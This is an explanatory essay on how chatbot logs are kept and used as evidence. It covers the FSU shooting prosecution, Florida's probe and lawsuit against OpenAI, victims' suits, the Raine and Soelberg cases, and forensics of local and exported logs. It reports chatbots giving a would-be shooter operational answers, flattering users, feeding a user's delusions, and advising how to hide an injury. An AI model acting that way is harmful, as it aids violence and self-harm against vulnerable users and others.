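The best-known American state laws on companion chatbots don't require providers to keep conversations either. New York requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. California requires much the same, and from July 2027 companies must also report to the state each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. A company could comply with the reporting rule by keeping a count and deleting every reply.

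A closer model is the federal law on child sexual abuse material. Once a provider reports such material to the national clearinghouse, it must preserve the contents of its report for a year, a period Congress lengthened from 90 days in 2024. But the duty covers only what the provider put in the report, so a company that submitted a user's prompts but not its chatbot's replies would not have to preserve the replies under this law.

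### Four policies compared

Providers or lawmakers could choose among four broad policies: keep every exchange for a fixed time, even if the user deletes it; keep only exchanges that software or staff have flagged; keep particular logs once someone requests it or reports the user; or let users decide. Consumers now have roughly the last option, except that some flagged chats are kept.

| Policy | Evidence lost | Innocent users exposed | Breach risk | Cost |
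|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for a fixed time | Least, until the time runs out | Almost all users | Highest | Low for storing text, high for securing and searching it |
| Flagged exchanges only | Whatever looked harmless | Those flagged by mistake | Smaller store, very sensitive contents | Low where flagging already exists |
| From a request or report | Whatever had already gone | Few | Low | Staff time for each request |
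| Users decide | Whatever users delete | Fewest against their wishes | Depends on their choices | Lowest |

If providers kept everything for a year, they would preserve the reply about sedatives, along with the chats of a great many people whom nobody suspects. OpenAI had about six million weekly users for every government request for content it received in the first half of 2026.

The benefit of longer retention is also limited, because most people don't delete most of their chats, and it makes no difference to the chats they keep. In the second half of 2025, at most 13 of the government's requests to OpenAI for content produced none, and deletion is only one possible reason. Some of the other requests may have produced a log with the crucial chat missing, so evidence could have been lost in more than 13 cases.

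Storing the text would be cheap. If an average conversation takes up 10 kilobytes, ten billion of them would fit into 100 terabytes, which costs a few thousand dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Pictures and recordings take up far more space, and protecting and searching the archive would cost much more than storing it. A leak could also be disastrous. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database of more than a million log entries, including chat histories, open to the internet. A rule requiring providers to keep replies longer would also miss careful criminals, who can run a free model on their own computers, where no provider has a log.

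Keeping only flagged exchanges exposes far fewer people, and Anthropic already does it. But flagging software is designed to detect danger, and a defendant often needs the part of a conversation that seemed harmless. If a novelist discusses her plot in one chat and asks about poisons in another, the software may flag only the second, and the provider would keep the question about poisons but delete the plot. Ordinary questions can matter to prosecutors too. Rinderknecht's question about a fire lit by cigarettes would probably not have been flagged, though it was the exchange prosecutors kept using through both trials. A store of flagged chats would also contain a large share of the most painful things users had typed, so each person in it would have more to lose from a leak.

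Preserving a log from the moment of a request or report affects the fewest uninvolved people while still keeping both sides of the conversation. However, it starts too late to recover the sedative exchange on May 4. It also favours the prosecution in the United States, where the defence needs a court order to start it. Lawmakers could let users, through their lawyers, place a hold on their own accounts. The provider would not have to disclose anything, so the hold would raise few of the privacy problems that a subpoena does. Holds on other people's accounts should still require a judge's approval, or an abusive former partner could use them to preserve someone's private conversations.

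A provider that reports a user to the police could also start a hold itself. Its staff have just read the conversation and judged it serious, so they know which account to preserve and should expect that a court may later want to read the replies.

Letting users decide how long replies are kept respects their privacy most. It also lets a guilty person destroy evidence, which worried Wang and Stein. But an innocent person can lose just as much, because he can choose well only if he can foresee being accused.

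The best of these for criminal cases seems to be preservation on request, open to both sides and combined with a short delay before deletion becomes final. The 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic allow already provide such a delay, though users can't make use of it. At a steady rate of deletion, extending it to 90 days would triple the number of deleted chats in storage. That might be worthwhile if many investigations miss the present limit by a few weeks, but OpenAI doesn't publish how many requests it fails to meet because the chat has already been deleted. It already counts the requests and the accounts disclosed, so it should be able to add that figure to its twice-yearly report without difficulty.

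## When the replies are used against the AI company

A provider that keeps a user's log may be keeping evidence against itself. On the morning of April 17, 2025, Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University (FSU), asked ChatGPT how many victims a shooting usually needs to get media coverage. ChatGPT gave him a rough number, and about a minute later he asked whether that many at FSU would be enough. ChatGPT replied that it almost certainly would, according to Orlando Weekly. Prosecutors allege that he opened fire at the student union just before noon, killing two people.

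Prosecutors can use these exchanges against Ikner, because his second question suggests that he had read the first reply and was applying it to his own campus. The widow of one of the men killed quotes the first reply in a lawsuit against OpenAI, as evidence that ChatGPT helped Ikner plan the shooting. Both the prosecution and the lawsuit could succeed, because a gunman can be guilty of murder and a company liable for negligence over the same death.

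Prosecutors, people suing the provider, and the provider itself need different parts of the log. A prosecutor can rely mostly on the user's prompts, and a reply that makes the chatbot look to blame may even help the user at sentencing. People suing the provider want the most harmful replies and anything that shows what its staff knew. The provider wants to show the refusals and warnings or, if there were few, that the answers look ordinary.

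### The Florida State University log

Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. No jury has yet weighed the log. His trial was planned for October 19, 2026, but Chaney (2026), in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*, reported in early September that it had moved to June 8, 2027. The state attorney cited unresolved defence issues, including Ikner's mental status.

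The Leon County State Attorney's Office gave the Florida Phoenix, a news site, more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, going back to March 2024. He used ChatGPT almost daily for homework, clothes, weight loss and advice about women. He also told it that he was suicidal, and asked at least three times about Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber. Court filings list more than 200 AI messages as evidence, according to Michigan Public. That is about one in 65, if both figures count messages the same way.

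People can easily mistake such a selection for the whole log. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Ikner had "over 200 exchanges with ChatGPT before the attack", which is probably the number in evidence. The difference matters to the case against OpenAI because a user's intentions look easy to spot in a few hundred messages, mostly about guns and shootings. A person would find them harder to spot among thousands of messages about haircuts and essays, though software can scan 13,000 messages very quickly.

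The selected evidence does include replies. WKMG's *News 6 reviews evidence in FSU campus shooting case* (2026) quotes transcripts in which Ikner asks where Florida sends school shooters and when the student union is busiest, each followed by ChatGPT's answer. The defence has the ChatGPT logs, but it told the court that the "overwhelming volume" of material from prosecutors, including those logs, created "serious challenges" for the proposed timetable, according to WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect set to make first in-person court appearance*. It asked the judge not to require it to name its trial witnesses by June 1.

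At 20 seconds a message, a lawyer could read the log's 13,000 messages in about nine working days. But in a capital case the defence also has to look for anything that might persuade jurors to spare the defendant's life, so it can't read only the messages about guns. His loneliness, his religious worries and what ChatGPT said about them could all matter. Florida's list of mitigating circumstances includes acting under the "substantial domination of another person". ChatGPT isn't a person, but the list ends with a general category that could cover its influence.

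The log became public because of the prosecution. Florida's public records law generally opens material to the public once prosecutors have given it to the defence. WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim* traces the messages to the state's discovery filing of July 31, 2025, and says that a local television station also obtained the logs from the state attorney. Discovery is meant to let the defendant see the prosecution's evidence, but here it also supplied evidence against OpenAI. It exposed other people too, since the messages include sexual remarks about a fellow student, who had no say in their publication.

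### "Significant advice" or "factual responses"

Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, and OpenAI have described the same ChatGPT replies in opposite ways. On April 21, 2026, Uthmeier said that ChatGPT had "offered significant advice to the shooter", according to WKMG's *Florida’s probe into OpenAI and the FSU shooting* (2026). OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters said that ChatGPT had provided "factual responses" using information widely available on the internet and had not encouraged harm, according to Schneider's *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (2026). The company repeated her sentence in a May statement quoted in PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

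Uthmeier's and OpenAI's descriptions both fit the reply about the student union. It gave a fact that anyone might look up, and that fact was useful to someone choosing when to attack. A student who wanted a quiet table could have asked the same question. Ikner's question was sinister because he asked it within a few hours of asking how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and what happens to school shooters. A reader who sees only the exchange about the student union can't choose between the two descriptions.

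OpenAI's description of the replies as factual doesn't fit all of them. When Ikner asked about ammunition, ChatGPT warned him that one combination was dangerous, then asked, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?" and offered to recommend a suitable gun or ammunition. That offer went beyond a factual response, though it was hardly encouragement to kill, since a shop assistant might say the same to a hunter.

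Uthmeier has also claimed more than the published replies support. In September he said that AI "picks the hour, chooses the place, and walks someone through the plan". If he had Ikner in mind, the part about the place is wrong, because Ikner named the student union in his own prompt. ChatGPT did give him a range of hours, and the shooting began within it. But none of the published exchanges shows Ikner telling ChatGPT about a plan.

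The replies also offer some evidence of how well ChatGPT could connect facts from different conversations. A few days before the shooting, it mentioned that Ikner had recently become a Christian, so it was retaining some facts, but it seems to have lost others. Ikner had told it that he was talking to a 15-year-old girl online, and it had answered that a relationship with her would be illegal. Months later it helped him ask an online girlfriend, apparently the same girl, for intimate pictures. OpenAI might use that lapse to argue that the system couldn't have connected the warning signs, and the victims might argue that the lapse itself was a defect.

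ChatGPT's last reply may matter less than its timing suggests. Three minutes before the shooting, Ikner asked how to turn off the safety on a shotgun, and ChatGPT told him. According to the widow's lawsuit, the shotgun then failed to fire and he went back to his car for a pistol. If so, ChatGPT's earlier replies about the pistol are more closely connected to the deaths.

Florida's two sets of prosecutors have slightly different interests. Those trying Ikner need jurors to see the murders as his own decision, while those investigating OpenAI need to show that ChatGPT's help mattered. A defence lawyer couldn't normally put the attorney general's press statements before a jury, but she could use the same replies to make the same argument.

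### Florida's criminal investigation

Uthmeier had already begun a civil inquiry when he announced the criminal investigation in April. He was also running for election that November, having reached the office by appointment. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists what the state's subpoena demanded:

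- all policies and internal training materials, from March 1, 2024 to April 17, 2026, on users' threats to harm others, users' threats to harm themselves, and cooperation with the police, including the reporting of possible crimes;
- every version of a policy that changed in that period, with the dates of the changes;
- charts of OpenAI's senior managers, and lists of everyone working on ChatGPT with their departments and roles, for March 1, 2024, October 1, 2024 and April 17, 2025;
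- everything OpenAI had published or said publicly about the shooting.

The subpoena covers a period starting in the month of the earliest messages in Ikner's log. The state did not request the log, which prosecutors had already reviewed. More surprisingly, it also did not request any moderation flags on his account or the instructions ChatGPT was running under when it answered him. "Training materials" on threats probably means guidance for employees. The state asked more about OpenAI's people and rules than about how the model produced these replies.

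This makes some sense under the law that Uthmeier cited. In Florida, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it, but prosecutors must prove that the helper intended the crime to happen. A reply can show that the user received help, but not that anyone at OpenAI intended a shooting, and probably nobody there knew of Ikner's questions when ChatGPT answered them. The most important evidence for this theory would be signs in a reply that ChatGPT had fitted its help to a crime the user had disclosed, together with proof that a person at the company knew and let it continue.

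Uthmeier said his office would examine "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". The last of these describes negligence, which is not enough to make someone an accomplice to murder. He acknowledged that the investigation was entering uncharted territory and that he wasn't certain OpenAI could be criminally liable. In September his office said the investigation was still ongoing.

That month Uthmeier proposed a new law instead of relying on the old one. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that prosecutors could charge companies that own, control or distribute an AI system that took part in a crime. Penalties would include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* adds that a company might have to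 suspend business in the state. There was no bill yet, and his office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend.

That omission affects what evidence prosecutors would need. The log might be almost enough for a conviction if a company were liable whenever its model gave help that a criminal used. But if the company were liable only for what its staff knew, prosecutors would also need flags, reviewers' notes and internal messages.

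### The state's civil suit

On June 1, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. PPC Land lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and failure to warn. In its announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Much of the case concerns advertising and children's data, and the model's replies appear mostly as examples of danger. No court has found these allegations true.

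Two of the examples show how a reply changes as lawyers pass it along. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) quotes what ChatGPT told Ikner about his pistol, but cites the widow's lawsuit as the source, although the state had the log. It also quotes ChatGPT's offer to help Darron Lee, the former NFL player, "sanity-check whether it lines up with a slip-and-fall". The quotation ends with a full stop in square brackets, which usually means a lawyer has cut a sentence short. In the longer extract that Law & Crime published, ChatGPT also offered to help him judge whether the injuries needed urgent attention.

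Florida left out the part of the sentence that supports OpenAI, much as a prosecutor might leave out a part that supports a defendant. The state used the shortened sentence as proof that ChatGPT volunteers information on disguising violence. The full sentence might still support that claim, but less clearly.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). On September 10, Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported that a federal judge had sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction. Later that month, Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's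 Models*. None of these steps required a court to decide what the replies to Ikner meant.

### The victims' suits

Tiru Chabba, one of the two men killed, worked for a company that supplied food to the university. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in Tallahassee on May 10, 2026. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT flattered Ikner, fed his delusions and failed to "connect the dots" between his loneliness, his interest in mass shootings and his questions about guns.

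The complaint's section on the conversations quotes three replies at length, which give information about media coverage, the busiest hours and how the country would react to a shooting. The lawyers mostly describe the flattery and encouragement without quoting it. Their descriptions may still be accurate, and OpenAI and reporters can check them against the public log. The complaint also includes some facts that help OpenAI, such as ChatGPT's advice that Ikner see a therapist.

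Joshi also alleges that ChatGPT never flagged the conversations for human review. A transcript alone can't prove this, though she may well be right. The company has said it identified Ikner's account after learning of the shooting and then contacted the police. It did not answer the Florida Phoenix's questions about how its reporting system works or exactly when it contacted them.

Other victims have since sued. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, did so in August, according to Cross (2026), *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*. Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* and Elizabeth Mall's complaint of the same title name Altman as a defendant too. Both were filed in the same federal court as Joshi's and appear to concern the same shooting.

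In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss one woman's suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it asked the court to dismiss three suits. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that it argued that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. At this stage a judge normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the defendant would then have broken the law, so even a ruling against OpenAI would not be a finding that ChatGPT helped cause the shooting.

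### Which part of a reply each argument needs

A claim that ChatGPT is defective depends less on the facts in a reply, such as the hours when a building is busy, than on how the model handles a conversation. Joshi alleges that OpenAI designed it to keep users engaged, so that it accepted what Ikner said and asked follow-up questions when it should have refused or interrupted. Her best evidence would therefore be the ends of the replies, such as the question about what he was planning, and the places where a safer system would have stopped. To show that the fault lay in the design, she would also need to show that ChatGPT regularly behaved this way, which one user's log can suggest but not prove.

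OpenAI's answer that ChatGPT isn't a product has some support in older cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had become badly ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability law covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. If a reply is only information, a court could treat it like a page of the encyclopedia. Joshi's lawyers point out that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a product on its website, but this is weak evidence, since banks also call their accounts products. Their comparison with other mass-marketed software is better, because ChatGPT, unlike a book, can remember its users and ask them questions.

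In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit against a companion chatbot company over her son's suicide. Conway let product claims proceed only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Her ruling doesn't bind the judge in Tallahassee, but it shows why plaintiffs now focus more on follow-up questions and missing safeguards than on wrong or dangerous facts.

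"Failure to warn" can mean two things in these cases. A company may have failed to tell customers or the public that its product was dangerous. For that claim, it matters whether the replies contained warnings, but most of the evidence is in marketing and safety research. Or the company may have failed to tell the police about a particular user. Uthmeier thinks OpenAI should have told them about Ikner. For this second claim, the prompts matter more than the replies because they contain the signs of danger. A reply could still help show that the system had detected those signs, for example if it had asked Ikner whether he was thinking of hurting someone.

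OpenAI also points out that someone else committed the crime. Courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the link between an earlier careless act and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. Lawyers on both sides would therefore look at what the user had revealed before each reply. They would also ask whether the reply gave him anything he lacked. Ikner could have learned when the student union was busiest by watching it, and as an FSU student he may already have known.

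In October, Joshi argued that OpenAI couldn't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No appeals court seems to have settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In *Garcia*, Conway said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that they do. The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), but the parties later settled.

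Even protected speech can lead to liability if the speaker knowingly uses it to help a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession. Under this defence, a reply that instructs or urges someone who has disclosed a crime would be much more dangerous to the company than a general answer, though the plaintiffs would still have to address the question of intent.

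Joshi's lawyers also expect OpenAI to invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for information provided by someone else. That defense would be stronger for a sentence ChatGPT copied from a website than for one it composed itself.

### How both sides can be right in *Raine*

In the suit over Adam Raine's death, his parents quote replies that they believe helped him to die. According to PPC Land's account of the allegations, ChatGPT told him in one reply, "I won't try to talk you out of your feelings", and in another suggested how to conceal an injury. In its defense, OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

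Both accounts can be true, because a model could recommend a crisis line in a hundred replies and help the user hide an injury in the next. The parents need only enough quotations to show that some replies were dangerous, which OpenAI's total doesn't disprove. But the total is evidence against any suggestion that ChatGPT only encouraged him.

The number of helpful replies depends on what one counts. Joshi's lawyers say that ChatGPT gave Ikner its standard suicide hotline message only twice, despite his many questions about suicide. OpenAI's total for Raine covers replies that directed him to seek help, which seems to be a broader category. By that measure, the advice that Ikner see a therapist would also count, raising his total above two. Google offered a vaguer version of this defence when a family sued over a Florida man's suicide, telling reporters that its chatbot, Gemini, had referred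 him to a crisis hotline "many times".

A jury would learn more from the order of the replies than from either side's total. If most of the directions to seek help came early and became rare as Raine grew more desperate, the count of 100 would be much less reassuring. If they continued to the end, and he repeatedly looked for ways around them, OpenAI could argue more strongly that the system had tried to stop him. The order would also show whether the harmful replies came straight after a direction to seek help, which might make the direction look like a formality. Extracts chosen by either party would not be enough to establish any of these patterns.

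A full transcript would stop the parties from arguing about what ChatGPT had told the user, but it wouldn't decide the case. A pharmacist who gives a customer good advice a hundred times and then sells him something lethal has still made the sale, though the earlier advice may affect how careless a jury thinks he was.

### Who controls the last conversations

Raine's parents could quote ChatGPT's replies because they had their son's chats, but the family of Suzanne Adams has only part of her son's chat log. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had posted videos online in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT. Florida's complaint says that ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy to suspect his mother of poisoning him. When she was annoyed that he had shut off a printer, it compared her reaction to that of someone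 "protecting a surveillance asset".

The estate of Soelberg's mother sued OpenAI in December 2025, and his own estate also sued. They allege that the company has withheld his conversations with ChatGPT from just before the killing. The published chats are the ones Soelberg chose to film, and he probably preferred those in which ChatGPT agreed with him. They don't show him discussing a plan to kill his mother. The last conversations might show ChatGPT encouraging him, urging him to get help or talking about something else. The families can't tell which without seeing them, though OpenAI may know if it has them.

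A provider can reasonably refuse such a request on privacy grounds. A dead man's chats may contain secrets about living people, and the Stored Communications Act arguably forbids a provider to release the chats without consent. His estate may be able to consent for him, since the highest court in Massachusetts held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017) that a dead man's personal representatives could consent to the release of his emails. Adams's estate is in a weaker position because she was the victim and not part of the conversation. In a lawsuit, a judge can protect privacy by limiting who reads the chats.

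OpenAI supplied fuller chats in *Raine*, whereas the estates accuse it of withholding such chats. The situations differ, since OpenAI was defending itself against a filed complaint in *Raine*. But if a company produces a full log when the log helps it and cites privacy when it doesn't, outsiders will find it hard to interpret a refusal, and even a sincere concern for privacy will look like concealment.

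### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

The February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, according to Michigan Public. Florida put the toll at nine in its complaint, probably including the shooter. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account months earlier for posts about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that employees were alarmed enough to consider telling the police, but the company decided against it and banned the account. OpenAI later told Canadian authorities that the shooter had opened another account after the ban.

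In the FSU case, anyone can read what ChatGPT told Ikner, but OpenAI has not said publicly whether its systems had flagged him before the attack. In the Canadian case, the public knows about the flag and the staff's discussion, but published accounts include little about ChatGPT's replies. The flag matters far more than the replies for a claim that the company should have warned the police, because it shows that people at OpenAI had read the posts and understood the danger. Without the replies, the flag would be much less useful for a claim that ChatGPT helped with the attack.

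OpenAI must have kept some record of the banned account to tell investigators about the second one, but that doesn't show that it kept the full conversations or gave them to the victims. The family of a critically wounded victim has sued the company. Ikner's prosecution brought his log into open court, but this shooter is dead and can't be prosecuted, so the families will have to rely on civil suits or on whatever investigators choose to publish. The public learned of the discussion among OpenAI's staff from a newspaper, not because the company had a duty to disclose it.

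### Keeping evidence against oneself

These cases give OpenAI a conflict of interest when it holds a user's log. A reply that reduces the user's blame may increase the company's, and a flag showing that the company had noticed the user may also increase it. OpenAI decides what to search for and, within the law, what to keep and whom to tell.

The conflict does not prove that OpenAI has hidden anything. OpenAI says it contacted the police about Ikner without being asked, and a company that destroyed relevant records after a well-known shooting would risk heavy penalties in the inevitable lawsuits. The risk of concealment is also smaller when someone else has a copy. Because Florida prosecutors had Ikner's messages, reporters could compare OpenAI's statement about "factual responses" with the actual replies. Outsiders cannot make that kind of comparison for OpenAI's flags, its reviewers' notes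 or conversations that survive only on its servers.

Badly defined liability could make this worse. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what Ikner planned. A company that scans conversations closely and keeps the results will find that argument harder to make than one that barely looks, because its records may show that it knew. If Florida's proposed law punished companies only for what they actually knew, they would have a reason to look less or delete sooner. That incentive would be weaker if the law also held companies responsible for what a careful company would have noticed, or if they had to keep the flags once the police or a victim's lawyer had asked for them.

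A court could also hold a copy under seal, as in *Raine*. If judges ordered this soon after a killing, before anyone knew whether the replies would hurt the user or the company, neither OpenAI nor the people suing it could choose which parts to keep.

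## What a complete record would have to contain

A judge who orders a sealed copy of a log must specify what the copy should include, because "all ChatGPT records" could mean a few typed questions or a large part of what OpenAI stores about a user and a model. How much the court needs depends on whether it is trying to establish what the user knew or why the system answered as it did.

In an invented case, Nora keeps the books for a small letting agency. One Friday she moves $4,000 from the account that holds tenants' deposits to her own, and prosecutors charge her with theft. She says she meant to repay the money on Monday and thought she was allowed to borrow it. That Friday afternoon, she had typed three messages to an AI assistant in the agency's accounting software. The software company had built the assistant on another company's model.

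### One exchange in four records

A record containing only Nora's prompts would show that at 4:02 she asked whether she could take money from the deposit account and put it back on Monday. She then typed "ok what if I call it a loan", and at 4:07, "great, doing it now". A court could conclude from these that she knew where the money came from and had at least mentioned repaying it. The prosecutor would probably argue that she had just been told no and that "loan" was her cover story, which the prompts alone can neither confirm nor refute.

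A complete record would contain both sides of the conversation, with the time and order of each message. In its first reply, the assistant told the user that she would need the agreement of whoever owned the money and a written record, such as a loan note. In its second, it said a loan was fine because "as the owner" she could borrow from the business for a few days. The bank recorded the transfer at 4:11, so the time of each reply is needed to show which ones she had received by then.

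The loan now looks less like a cover story because the assistant had suggested it, and the second reply is some evidence that Nora made an honest mistake. But she knew she was an employee, not the owner, so she could have seen that the permission was based on an error. She also never asked for the agreement the first reply had mentioned. A jury could decide either way, but it would at least be considering what she had read.

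The times matter because a permission that arrived at 4:15 would not excuse a transfer at 4:11. A good copy would also include any replies Nora had discarded. A printout of the screen would miss these because many chat apps display only the newest version.

**The settings.** The conversation doesn't explain why the assistant called Nora the owner. The software company's system prompt may have told the model to assume that every customer owned the business. In that case the mistake was the company's, and other bookkeepers may have received the same permission. Or the assistant's memory may have held a note from March, when Nora claimed to own the agency. Then she supplied the false premise herself, which would hurt her defence. So the settings can affect both the user's guilt and the company's responsibility.

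The settings also include the exact model version, the sampling settings (which control how much chance affects the choice of words), and any tools the model used, such as a web search. If the assistant had opened the agency's ledger, where the account was labelled "tenants' deposits", an auditor would want to know why it ignored the label in its reply.

**The provider's internal records.** The model's maker might have a moderation flag from 4:02 for possible fraud, with a score too low to send the exchange to a human reviewer. It might also have a reasoning trace that mentions the money could belong to tenants. An auditor could conclude that the system had detected the risk and approved the loan anyway. That would interest a tenant suing the company, but it would add very little to Nora's trial because she saw neither the flag nor the trace.

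The software company has the system prompt and the memory, and the model's maker has the flag and the trace, so a preservation request would have to go to both.

### Why asking again cannot replace a lost reply

If the second reply were lost, Nora's lawyer could not reliably recover it by typing the same prompts into the assistant, because a language model's answers vary. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Even if each token had a 95 percent chance of matching the original, a 200-token reply would match in full only about once in 28,500 attempts (0.95^200 is about 0.000035).

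The exact wording might not matter if every version had the same gist. But suppose the assistant refuses this request 70 percent of the time. In ten independent reruns, the chance of at least one non-refusal is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent, so Nora's lawyer could almost certainly find a reply that let her go ahead. The prosecutor could find a refusal even more easily, since the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.3^10, which is above 99.999 percent. Each would have shown a reply the assistant could have given Nora, without establishing which reply she received.

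A fairer test would report every rerun. Ten reruns are too few, because the usual margin of error on a refusal rate of 70 percent would be about 28 percentage points. With a thousand reruns, the margin would fall to about three points. The court would then know the rate quite well, but it could conclude only that Nora's own reply had a 70 percent chance of being a refusal.

Her next message would help show whether the lost reply was permissive. Suppose that people type something like "great, doing it now" after 60 percent of permissive replies and 5 percent of refusals. If she typed that, Bayes' rule raises the chance that her lost reply was permissive from 30 percent to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.035), or about 84 percent. There would still be almost a one in six chance that it was a refusal, and nobody has measured the 60 and 5 percent rates assumed here.

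All these calculations assume that the tester can run the same system, which is often impossible. A provider can change a model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. A lawyer who in May reran a conversation from those days would have tested a different version of GPT-4o. Providers also retire models. A tester who has only the prompts can't rebuild the conversation, because each of the assistant's replies depended on its earlier ones, and perhaps on a note in its memory that has since changed.

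The closest thing to an experiment on rebuilding lost text comes from contract law. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest. The lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and the models 88 percent. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 percent of the time when it was unusual. A reconstruction of a chatbot's lost replies would therefore be least reliable for unusual ones, such as approval of something it normally refuses, and those are the replies that matter most to a defendant.

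Arbel and Hoffman argue that courts could weigh such predictions as ordinary evidence that the other side can contest. This makes more sense for contracts than for prosecutions. A judge often has to fill a gap in a contract, but a jury never has to decide what a lost reply contained. The jury can acquit if the missing reply leaves a reasonable doubt.

### What remains on a user's own computer

In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested what an investigator could recover from three free programs that run models on the user's own machine. LM Studio is an ordinary app with a chat window, Ollama can run from typed commands, and llama.cpp is a minimal program whose code the other two use. Murtuza entered ten harmless prompts in each program on Windows and on Linux, shut the machine down and searched a copy of the disk.

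| Program | Prompts on disk | Replies on disk |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All | All, with times, model and settings |
| Ollama, typed commands | All | None in the history file |
| llama.cpp, prompt typed as part of the launch command | All | None in the command history |
| llama.cpp, interactive chat | None | None |

Ollama's history file contains only the user's prompts, most likely because it is meant to let people reuse earlier commands. A case file with prompts but no replies may therefore result from how the software works rather than from a prosecutor's selection. Investigators should still check Ollama's server log, which may contain the replies if the user had turned on detailed logging. For an interactive chat in llama.cpp, investigators can hope to recover the replies only by copying the computer's memory before anyone turns it off.

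LM Studio also saves the system prompts that its users write, including unfinished drafts. On a home computer the user usually writes the model's instructions, so these prompts can be evidence about him. For example, a user who told the model never to warn him could hardly argue in his defense that it gave no warning. Even LM Studio's record is incomplete, because the program inserts the user's words into a template before the model receives them, and the final text appears only in a live stream that is lost unless someone saves it.

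One advantage of local models for a court is that an expert could run the same model years later, because the model file often stays on the disk and Ollama stores hash values that identify it exactly. But she would get the original reply only if the program had recorded the random numbers it used and she could reproduce everything else about the run.

Murtuza suggests that choosing llama.cpp over LM Studio may show technical skill and an awareness of forensic methods. This is weak evidence of guilt, because many programmers use llama.cpp for its speed. Murtuza tested versions from August 2025, and later versions may store more or less data.

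### What an export contains

For a cloud service such as ChatGPT, the user's own copy is usually an export. In early 2024, ABA Journal's *Can generative AI prompts be used for evidence?* described an export made by Craig Ball, a lawyer and expert on electronic evidence. It contained all his chats, but no proper timestamps and no user name. Ball pointed out that evidence often depends on when a person knew something, and asked how a court could tell that the user hadn't put the file together himself.

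Later exports seem to be better. In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025), researchers simulated crimes involving the Windows app and then examined the computer. They found user information in the exported files, and further timestamps when they compared the human-readable version with the machine-readable one. The two findings may be compatible, since someone who opened only the readable version in 2024 could have missed times stored in the other. A lawyer should therefore keep the whole export, not just the page that opens in a browser, and note its date, because a company can change the format at any time.

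An exported file is easy to edit even with better timestamps, so Ball's question about trust remains. Comparing the file with the provider's copy is a useful check, but when the provider is also a defendant, someone needs to be able to check that copy too.

### Logs that reveal changes

Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, meaning that later changes become detectable. The usual method is a chain of hash values:

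h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

Here record_i is the log's i-th entry, H is a function that computes a hash value, and the two bars mean joining data end to end. Each hash value therefore depends on the new entry and, through the previous hash value, on every earlier entry.

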